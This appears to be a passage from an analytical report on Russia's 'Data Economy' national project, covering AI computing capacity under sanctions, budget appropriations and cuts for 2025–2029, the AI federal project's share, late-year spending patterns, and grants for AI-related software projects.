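The baseline closely matches the combined capacity of the Russian machines in the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. The November 2022 list included seven, with a total of about 0.074 exaflops. Three belonged to Yandex and two to Sber, and these five provided more than 90% of the total. The ranking covers only machines that their owners submit, and Russian companies have had good reason not to disclose new hardware since the sanctions of 2022, so it may miss newer machines.

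Those sanctions are the main obstacle to growth. The United States and its allies ban exports of advanced chips to Russia, which cannot make comparable ones. Russian buyers can still get some through intermediaries in other countries, but they pay more and cannot count on support from the manufacturer. Small, irregular deliveries are a particular problem for AI, because training a large model usually takes thousands of similar chips working together for weeks.

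The project's published measures do little to fill the gap. They support research centres, AI companies and the creation of datasets, and some centres may spend part of their funding on computing. But neither the brochure nor the Unified Plan's section on the data market mentions new data centres or subsidised computing time, though the federal projects' passports might.

The United States has tried a more direct approach with the National AI Research Resource, a two-year pilot that began in 2024. According to Туровец and Марчук, it gives researchers, students and small companies grants or tokens to exchange for time on government and corporate machines. A Russian university or small company without its own cluster has to rent capacity commercially, often from Yandex or Sber, which also develop competing AI models.

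## How much money does the project have, and how has that changed?

Federal budgets and the latest draft budget assign the project about 776 billion rubles for 2025–2029. That is already more than the 700 billion Putin promised, and it doesn't yet include 2030. About 52 billion rubles, or 7%, goes to the AI federal project. In autumn 2026 the government cut the project's planned funding for 2027 and 2028, but AI funding fell only slightly.

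### The 700 billion promise and the yearly budgets

The minimum of 700 billion rubles that Putin set in 2024 averages about 117 billion a year over six years. Every yearly appropriation so far (money budgeted, not necessarily spent) is above that average.

The government plans the federal budget three years ahead and revises the plan each autumn, so the same year can appear in three budgets. The table combines the budget brochure for 2025–2027, the finance ministry's next brochure, *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025), and the latest figures from CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026).

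| Appropriations, billion rubles | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First budget, late 2024 | 136.2 | 162.0 | 167.3 | – | – |
| Draft of September 2025 | – | 155.3 | 168.9 | 183.7 | – |
| 2026 appropriation and draft for 2027–2029 | – | 169.4 | 147.1 | 163.1 | 160.5 |

On these figures, the running total reaches 616 billion at the end of 2028 and passes 700 billion during 2029. The government could therefore give the project 42 billion a year in 2029 and 2030, about a quarter of the current plan for 2029, and still reach the promised minimum.

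The project is due to get 8% more in 2027 than in 2025, but forecast inflation would cancel out the increase. In September 2025 the finance ministry forecast inflation of 4% in both 2026 and 2027, or 8.2% over the two years. At 2025 prices, the 147.1 billion planned for 2027 is worth about 136 billion, roughly the same as the project's funding in 2025.

In the first budget, the project received 2.3% of the total 2025 funding for national projects. Almost half of the total went to the national project "Family", which pays for benefits and housing support.

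### Which federal projects get the most?

The first budget divided the money as follows:

| Federal project, billion rubles | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Public Administration | 63.4 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 45% |
| Internet Access Infrastructure | 23.3 | 27.8 | 21.6 | 16% |
| Digital Platforms in the Social Sphere | 8.0 | 19.4 | 27.2 | 12% |
| Cybersecurity Infrastructure | 12.2 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 8% |
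| Domestic Solutions | 13.9 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 7.7 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6% |
| Applied Research and Advanced Development | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3% |
| Personnel for Digital Transformation | 2.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 3% |
| State Statistics | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1% |

A small reserve makes up the rest. Digital Public Administration gets almost eight times as much as AI. Together, Digital Public Administration and internet access get about 60% of the money, so the budget is mainly for government IT systems and networks. Some of those systems may use AI, but the budget does not show how much of their cost is for AI.

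Among the smaller projects, the draft for 2027–2029 raises funding for staff training from 6.1 billion in 2027 to 11.5 billion in 2029, and for Domestic Solutions from 7.0 to 12.2 billion. It cuts funding for social platforms compared with the first budget. ПРАЙМ's *На нацпроект по цифровой трансформации выделят более 470 миллиардов рублей* (2026) puts their funding at just over 29 billion for all three years, barely more than the first budget planned for 2027 alone.

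### How much goes to AI?

The AI figures for 2027–2029 come from *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (РИА Новости, 2026), and the 2026 appropriation comes from CNews. The shares are these amounts divided by the project totals above.

| AI federal project | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First budget, billion rubles | 7.7 | 10.0 | 8.8 | – | – |
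| Share of the national project | 5.7% | 6.2% | 5.3% | – | – |
| Latest figures, billion rubles | – | 9.2 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Share of the national project | – | 5.4% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 8.5% |

AI funding falls by about 5% in 2027, but its share of the national project rises because the project's total funding falls faster. AI funding is due to grow by almost half in 2028, but plans for later years are the least reliable part of a Russian budget. The national project's total for 2028 fell by 11% between the drafts of 2025 and 2026.

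On 17 November 2026, Ведомости reported in *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* that the authorities might raise the AI federal project's budget by 60%, giving priority to introducing Russian neural networks across the economy. This would fit the government's draft plan for AI adoption.

It is unclear which years the 60% increase applies to. If it applies only to 2027, it would add about 5 billion rubles and bring that year's funding to 13.9 billion, slightly above the level planned for 2029. If it applies to all of 2027–2029, it would add about 21 billion and bring the three-year total to 56 billion. The table excludes the increase because it is unclear whether the final budget includes it.

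### The cut of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the project's planned funding for 2026–2028 fell by about 28 billion rubles, according to CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026), which cites Коммерсантъ. Digital public administration and network infrastructure gained 48.6 billion rubles over the same period. The digital ministry called the reduction a planned update of the project's spending during preparation of the three-year budget.

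The September 2025 draft gave the project 507.9 billion rubles for 2026–2028. The 2026 appropriation and the new draft add up to 479.6 billion, which is 28.3 billion less. Funding for 2026 rose by 14 billion, but funding fell by 22 billion for 2027 and by 21 billion for 2028.

The comparison also seems to leave out a large addition of 44.6 billion rubles for communication and broadcasting satellites. The finance ministry added this money to the project in November 2025 by amending the draft 2026 federal budget, as www1.ru reported in *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025). Part of it was for six "Express" satellites from Roscosmos, the state space corporation, under a programme to replace eight of Russia's twelve civilian geostationary satellites by 2031. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the budget on 20 November, as TASS reported in *State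 Duma passes draft federal budget for 2026-2028*.

If the amendments made no other cuts to the project, the budget the Duma passed gave it about 552 billion rubles for 2026–2028. The fall from that figure is about 73 billion, or 13%. The satellites may also account for much of the 48.6 billion gain, since they count as network infrastructure and were not in the September 2025 draft.

If the cut and the gain are measured from the same starting point, the remaining federal projects lost about 77 billion between them. Social platforms probably lost the most, given how far their funding has fallen since the first budget. AI lost much less. Its funding for 2026 and 2027 together fell from 18.8 billion in the first budget to 17.8 billion in the latest figures.

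The government does revise its plans every autumn, as the ministry says, but a routine revision can raise or lower funding, so this doesn't explain why the total fell. Pressure on the whole federal budget is a likely reason. The first budget planned a deficit of 1.2 trillion rubles for 2025, and by September 2025 the finance ministry expected 5.7 trillion.

### Why is so much of the money spent in December?

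The project spends its money late in the year. The finance ministry publishes spending as a percentage of the yearly plan:

| Date | Data Economy | All national projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1 December 2025 | 64.1% | 84.7% |
| 1 February 2026 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 1 April 2026 | 11.2% | 19.8% |

The December 2025 figure was the second lowest of the 18 national projects listed in Business Magazine's *84.7% of the Planned Volume Expended on National Projects* (2025). If the plan for the year was still 136.2 billion rubles, the project had spent about 87 billion in eleven months and had 49 billion left for December. To use it all, officials would have had to spend about six times the monthly average for those eleven months.

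The type of spending explains part of the delay. The "Family" project pays benefits throughout the year and had spent 86% by the same date. A digital ministry that orders a new information system usually has to hold a tender, sign a contract and wait for delivery before it pays most of the price. Grants also take time because officials must first set the rules and choose the winners. Agencies have a strong reason to finish their payments near the end of the year, since they may lose money they have not used.

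Spending that is low in early December can still catch up by the end of the year. TASS reported that the Digital Economy programme had spent 99.7% of its 2024 plan by 1 January 2025, and that the national projects of that period had spent 99.6% overall. The risk is that the money will be spent badly, because an official with a few weeks left has less time to check a contractor's work and more reason to accept it.

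In 2025, its first year, the project had used only 2.4% of its plan after two months, TASS reported. Spending was faster in 2026, reaching 2.8% by 1 February, according to TASS's *Russia's budget spending on national projects totals $4.9 bln*. By 1 April it had reached 11.2%, or about 19 billion rubles of the 2026 appropriation, according to TASS's *Expenditures on National Projects in Russia total $17.1 bln*. That was still well below the average for all national projects, which was slightly lower than the 22.9% reported for the same date in 2025 in TASS's *Expenditures on National Projects in Russia total $15.9 bln* (2025).

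These percentages cover the whole national project, so they do not show how quickly the AI federal project spends its share.

### Grants for major AI projects

The government also supports AI through "particularly significant projects", in which companies develop and introduce Russian software for key industries. The scheme began in 2022, before the national project, and covers many kinds of software besides AI.

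In August 2026 Grigorenko, then deputy prime minister, approved 24 new projects worth 14.4 billion rubles, as the government newspaper Российская газета reported. They cover transport, manufacturing and trade, and agriculture. The government has selected more than 200 projects since 2022, and companies have completed 128 of them.

Grigorenko's office said at the time that it was considering higher grants for projects that use AI. According to РИА Новости, grants could cover up to 80% of a project's cost instead of 50%. For a system that costs 100 million rubles, the company's own share would fall from 50 million to 20 million. More companies might then try expensive or uncertain uses of AI, but with less of their own money at stake, they would also have less reason to drop a failing project.

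Covering a larger share of project costs would also require a larger budget or fewer grant winners. A fund of 4 billion rubles can support projects worth 8 billion if grants cover 50% of costs, but only 5 billion if they cover 80%.

Only part of the 14.4 billion rubles is state money. In the round that began in May 2025, the government selected 49 projects, but only 17 received grants, worth 3.2 billion rubles in total, according to Interfax (2025). The grants averaged 188 million rubles. If the 2026 round follows the same pattern, companies will pay most of its cost themselves.

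### What Russia spends on AI outside the project

Russian regions also spend on AI from their own budgets, in addition to the AI federal project. Tatarstan plans to spend 5 billion rubles on its AI programme between 2026 and 2030, as Realnoe Vremya reports in *Ilya Nachvin*. The money will go towards two AI laboratories, a chatbot for farmers, AI clubs for schoolchildren and software that checks homework. This averages a billion rubles a year, about a ninth of what the AI federal project received for the whole country in 2026.

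Other federal programmes are also larger than the AI project, although only some of their money relates to AI. CNews reports that the draft for 2027–2029 allocates more than 1 trillion rubles to the digital ministry's state programmes, less than half of it for the Data Economy project. The regulator Roskomnadzor is due to get 99 billion, including 68 billion to maintain systems that control the internet, almost twice the AI federal project's 35 billion.

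Companies probably spend far more on AI than the project does. The national AI strategy's 2022 baseline for AI investment, 123 billion rubles, is more than 13 times the AI federal project's appropriation for 2026. HSE found in a survey that organisations using AI spent about 15% of their digital technology budgets on it. They spent 32% of that money on machinery and equipment and 17% on software.

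The 13.6 billion planned for the AI federal project in 2029 is less than 2% of the strategy's 850 billion investment target for 2030. Russia can reach that target only if companies, including state-owned ones such as Sber, provide most of the money.
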